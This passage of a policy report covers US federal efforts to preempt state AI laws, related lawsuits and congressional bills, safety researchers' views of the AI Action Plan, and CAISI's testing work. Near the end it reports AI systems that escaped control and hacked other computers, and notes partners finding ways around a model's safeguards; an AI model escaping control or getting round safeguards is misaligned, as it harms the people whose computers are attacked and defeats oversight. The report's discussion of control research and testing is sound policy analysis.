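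Trump's December order also told the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Carr told senators he would be "open-minded" about it, as FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025) reported. But the FCC's 90-day deadline runs from the date Commerce publishes its list, so Commerce's delay held up this work too.

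### What happened in court

The December order also directed the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set it up in January 2026. It is separate from the group that the department formed in November to coordinate its own enforcement cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

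The order suggested the task force argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. Bullock thought this would probably fail against the best-known laws. The Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case about California's rules for pork, that state laws generally survive such challenges unless they deliberately favor local businesses over out-of-state ones. An older test lets courts strike down a law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had argued that state AI laws fail this test because they are unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock replied that legislators are entitled to make that judgment and courts would be reluctant to overrule them.

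No court has settled the question. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but the state rewrote the act before a judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The White House therefore got a weaker law without winning its case. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change but are unlikely to fully explain it, since the legislature had amended the act before.

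The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opposed the same Colorado law on different grounds. It argues that a state which makes a developer alter a model's truthful answers is requiring the developer to deceive customers, which federal law forbids. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement making this argument, with Colorado's act as an example. Colorado had already repealed the provisions in question, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law and does not bind courts. EPIC told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt state law.

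In August the Justice Department backed xAI in another case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which turns photographs of people into fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views in someone else's lawsuit. The White House had earlier said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. The filing makes Peterson-Cassin's warning about deepfaked revenge porn, which had sounded exaggerated in July 2025, look more reasonable. Bullock had also noticed that the order's exception for child safety laws covers only the president's proposals to Congress and does not restrict the task force.

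### States kept legislating

States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to figures from the tracking firm MultiState reported by S&P Global. The Associated Press story *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that legislators introduced even more bills in 2026, some of them sponsored by Republicans. By June, Illinois legislators had almost unanimously passed a bill whose sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that the state was "pretty independent." Like existing requirements in California and New York, the bill would make large developers have protocols for preventing catastrophes, but it would also require an independent audit.

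Many of the newer state bills are narrower than earlier attempts to regulate AI in general. Federal threats are not the only reason. Governors had also vetoed or discouraged broader bills that they thought would burden the industry.

Utah is a better example of the pressure that Bullock expected on Republican states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. The White House called the bill unfixable, and Fiefia withdrew it in 2026. But he plans to introduce it again next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). We can't tell from one bill how many others legislators quietly abandoned or never wrote.

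### The fight moves to Congress

Congress can preempt state AI laws, and the White House asked it to in a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026. The framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", along with protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. In June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House released a draft bill that would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. It would also have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This combination of federal safeguards and limits on the states was closer to what Labrador had wanted, but leading members of both parties still criticized the draft harshly.

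The main House bill in late 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws to AI, protect minors, and regulate the businesses and people who use AI systems. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption", which would let state laws stay in force if they are more protective than the federal one.

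Some arguments for a national standard have grounds other than Trump's dislike of regulation. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association complained of online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can collect or keep to do so. He said such conflicts are particularly expensive for small businesses, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. Alan Butler of EPIC agreed that federal law could bring consistency, but said Congress should match the strongest state protections. He said courts could resolve cases where state and federal rules directly contradict each other in the usual way.

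Fiefia, also on the panel, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's online safety to the states. He opposed the bill's three-year limit on state AI regulation, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

As of early December 2026, Congress has not enacted any of these proposals, and no court has ruled on the arguments of the task force or the FTC. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes a broad ban on state laws less likely. Floor preemption would leave more state laws in place, but someone would have to decide which of them are "more protective" than the federal law. That could be difficult when, for example, a state requires more frequent audits but fewer disclosures.

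## How did AI safety researchers judge the plan and its reliance on CAISI?

Many people who work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, liked the plan more than they had expected to. The weekly AI newsletter Transformer, in *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, described expectations beforehand as "rock bottom". Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Transformer that parts of the plan moved policy in the right direction. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was "pretty happy" with much of it, and Brad Carson told the newsletter it was "cautiously promising".

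Low expectations partly explain the favorable reactions. The proposed moratorium on state AI laws had failed only three weeks earlier, and several researchers were relieved that the plan did not revive it. Mowshowitz found it hard to imagine this White House approving a much better plan.

But Charlie Bullock of LawAI also defended the plan on its merits, telling Transformer that it succeeded because it recognized that "safety and innovation aren't conflicting values". Mowshowitz made the same point more concretely, arguing that nobody can deploy a system they can't rely on, so even an official who cares only about beating China should want far more safety research than the US now does.

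### The provisions they praised

Mowshowitz was "pleasantly surprised" to find a section on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability might let researchers find a flaw inside a model that its answers do not reveal, control systems limit the damage a misbehaving model can do, and robustness means that a model keeps working properly when someone tries to trick it. Joe O'Brien of IAPS wanted the proposed Pentagon research program to cover subjects that companies neglect, such as how several AI systems behave when they interact. Transformer cautioned that the section could turn out to be "little more than lip service" because the plan did not say how much the government would spend.

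Bullock put the evaluations of national security risks first among his ten highlights, and said the government needed the staff, expertise and legal authority to guard against those risks. Mowshowitz was also enthusiastic, but asked how officials would get to test models before release and what they would do if they found something dangerous, neither of which the plan covered.

The biosecurity section surprised many people, according to Transformer. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a malicious customer could try to order the parts of a dangerous virus. The plan required federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen for such orders. It also asked OSTP to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, so that a buyer whom one company turned away could not go to another. Mowshowitz considered biological weapons the biggest practical near-term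 danger and thought these measures very helpful but nowhere near sufficient.

Judging by the public record, the screening rules in August 2026, a year after the plan, were much the same as the ones Trump had inherited. The Wilson Center found that a 2024 framework already required federally funded life scientists to use suppliers that attest to screening. The center found no government-wide replacement with the enforcement the plan had called for, and no system for sharing information about customers.

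The plan's incident response measures were meant to prepare the government for an AI failure or an AI-assisted attack. NIST and CAISI would work with companies on standards and portable equipment for response teams, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would add AI to its instructions for handling incidents. A new center would pass warnings about AI threats to the operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Bullock liked that such preparation puts no direct burden on innovation. Christopher Covino of IAPS called this a strong start. But he also wanted a group modeled on the government's arrangement for major cyberattacks, which would coordinate the federal response when a major AI incident hits several industries at once.

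Location checks address chip smuggling. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a buyer in another country can ship them there. Peter Wildeford of IAPS cited a Financial Times investigation that found smugglers had taken more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China while officials were writing the plan. His colleague Onni Aarne, who had co-written an early report on location checks, suggested that the government start by working with Nvidia to try the checks in high-risk countries.

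The plan only proposed to "explore" location checks for chips. Aarne warned that the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls would need more money from Congress to act on what it learned from them. Congress was already considering a bill on such checks, the Chip Security Act. Transformer reported the same week that a House committee was looking to replace the bill's continuous checks with periodic ones, and that trade groups still called its requirements "burdensome".

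### What they thought was missing

America's AI Action Plan does not mention loss of control, artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) or superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Kleinman called the omission of loss of control a "missed opportunity". Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose comments Mowshowitz summarized, saw some good things in the plan but thought it failed to take seriously what David Sacks, one of its three signatories, had called a "potential successor species". Stewart contrasted the plan with three cases in which governments had acted as if the problem were urgent: the Manhattan Project, the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, and Operation Warp Speed, which sped up Covid vaccines.

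Oliver Guest and O'Brien, at IAPS, objected to framing AI as a race against China. They argued that an AI system that no human controls would threaten both countries, so the two might need to agree on limits. For example, they could agree to preserve models' reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, which makes the models comparatively easy to supervise.

Mowshowitz replied that the plan was trying to prepare the country for AGI "as best its authors can without explaining that it is doing this". He gave no direct evidence of what the drafters intended, but many of the recommendations fit his reading. For example, interpretability research could help people detect a model that resists correction, even if the official reason for funding it is military reliability.

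If a plan does not name a danger, agencies with little money may later choose not to test for it. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models created a benchmark only for cyber capabilities. Such a benchmark can show how well a model breaks into computers, but may not show whether it would do so unasked. Mowshowitz was therefore probably right that the plan would help with risks it did not mention, though not that the omission was harmless. He wrote in response to Stewart that "reality does not grade on a curve", conceding much of this.

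Critics also objected to how little the plan required of American companies. Transformer pointed out that better evaluation methods are useful only if developers evaluate their models, which the plan did not require. Oscar Delaney of IAPS noted that the plan would have the government watch foreign AI developers closely but ask for little transparency from domestic ones. He worried most about models that companies use internally before the public knows they exist, and suggested that Congress protect employees who report dangers. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic praised the plan in detail and then called for transparency standards and stronger export controls.

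Jenny Marron of IAPS noted that Trump's three executive orders dealt only with promoting and speeding up AI. Agencies had lost staff and money, and she doubted that the security measures would be carried out without their own orders. According to the Wilson Center, one later presidential memorandum directed agencies to plan high-security computing and form security partnerships with companies, and another addressed cloud security for national security systems.

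### A small agency with a long list of tasks

IAPS staff were pleased that the plan mentioned CAISI 17 times, because until about six weeks earlier they had not been sure the center would survive. They noted that no statute established CAISI, so it depended on the goodwill of whoever ran the Commerce Department. Shaun Ee and O'Brien asked Congress to write CAISI into law and give it adequate resources. Frazier doubted that NIST had the capacity for its new work.

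By early May 2026, CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some of their models before release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, took these figures from CAISI's own announcement. They show that developers were willing to cooperate, but not how thorough the tests were or whether any company changed a model because of them. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit on machine learning security, told Goldman that many of the risks lie inside models, where only the vendors can see them.

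CAISI also published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. The Wilson Center took these as evidence of "an operating evaluation function rather than a single report", though it could not find out how other agencies used the results.

Congress approved up to $10 million for CAISI in January 2026, about one-eighth of what the British institute gets each year, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Even the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, said CAISI lacked "appropriate funding", Goldman reported.

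CAISI's leadership was also unstable. In April 2026 the administration dismissed a new director, Collin Burns, days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and unnamed officials said nobody had told them about his appointment. His replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

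### The June 2026 order and the secret framework

Anthropic's Mythos model, which can find and exploit security flaws in software, made the White House much more interested in testing. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that future models should be released to the public only after developers had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman this was "a 180" for the administration. She also worried that evaluations would become a political tool.

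The order that Trump signed on 2 June fell far short of requiring the kind of approval that drugs need. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), requires the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as authorizing a mandatory license or approval.

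Mowshowitz's question about testing before release thus got a partial answer. Officials can test a system if the developer agrees, but the order does not say what happens if they find something dangerous. But the government does have some compulsory powers. According to the Wilson Center, it used a temporary export control that same month to limit foreigners' access to Anthropic's system, after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards.

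The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with evaluating frontier models before release, a claim that is hard to accept given CAISI's earlier tests. The bigger change was in which agencies lead. The order does not mention CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role, telling the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary through NIST's director.

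A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the report and added that CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter on 30 June (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that CAISI's published work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

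The pause seems to conflict with the Wilson Center's finding, as of 27 August, that CAISI had a working evaluation program. But the audit counted everything CAISI had published by then, which may include reports from before June, and an agency can keep testing without publishing. The Kimi K3 assessment is harder to explain. Moonshot unveiled that model in July, so CAISI must have published at least one assessment after officials told it to stop. They may have made an exception for Chinese models or for joint work with Britain. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press described CAISI as no longer publishing its research.

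The testing framework is secret too. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had finalized it in August but not released it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Classifying a cyber benchmark makes sense because its questions could help attackers, but it is less clear why the public shouldn't know which companies take part or what they have agreed to do if a model proves dangerous.

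### Self-policing and a new name

By September 2026 AI companies had disclosed several incidents in which their systems escaped control and hacked other computers. Trump responded on 29 September with a voluntary accord. Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk. They promised "robust internal controls", an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

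Trump called the accord "morally binding", and according to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan saw the accord more favorably, as an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. The outside audits go further than any of the plan's requests to developers. But the auditors' reports go to company boards, which does little for the public transparency that Delaney and Anthropic had wanted. By November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

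Around the same time, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Safety researchers had complained that the plan never mentioned superintelligence, but the order did not address their concern because the government now uses the term for all AI, including a chatbot that helps people find public services.

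CAISI also moved closer to the president. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the administration had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

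Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this work. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

The new reporting line changes less than it might seem to, because CAISI was always part of an executive department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it around April, according to the report that Reuters relayed. Cairncross was also among the officials who told it to stop publishing in June. The critics can therefore already point to White House interference with what the public sees. The hoped-for funding had not arrived by November, when the budget was still $10 million. Outsiders cannot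 check whether anyone has altered a finding until CAISI publishes again.
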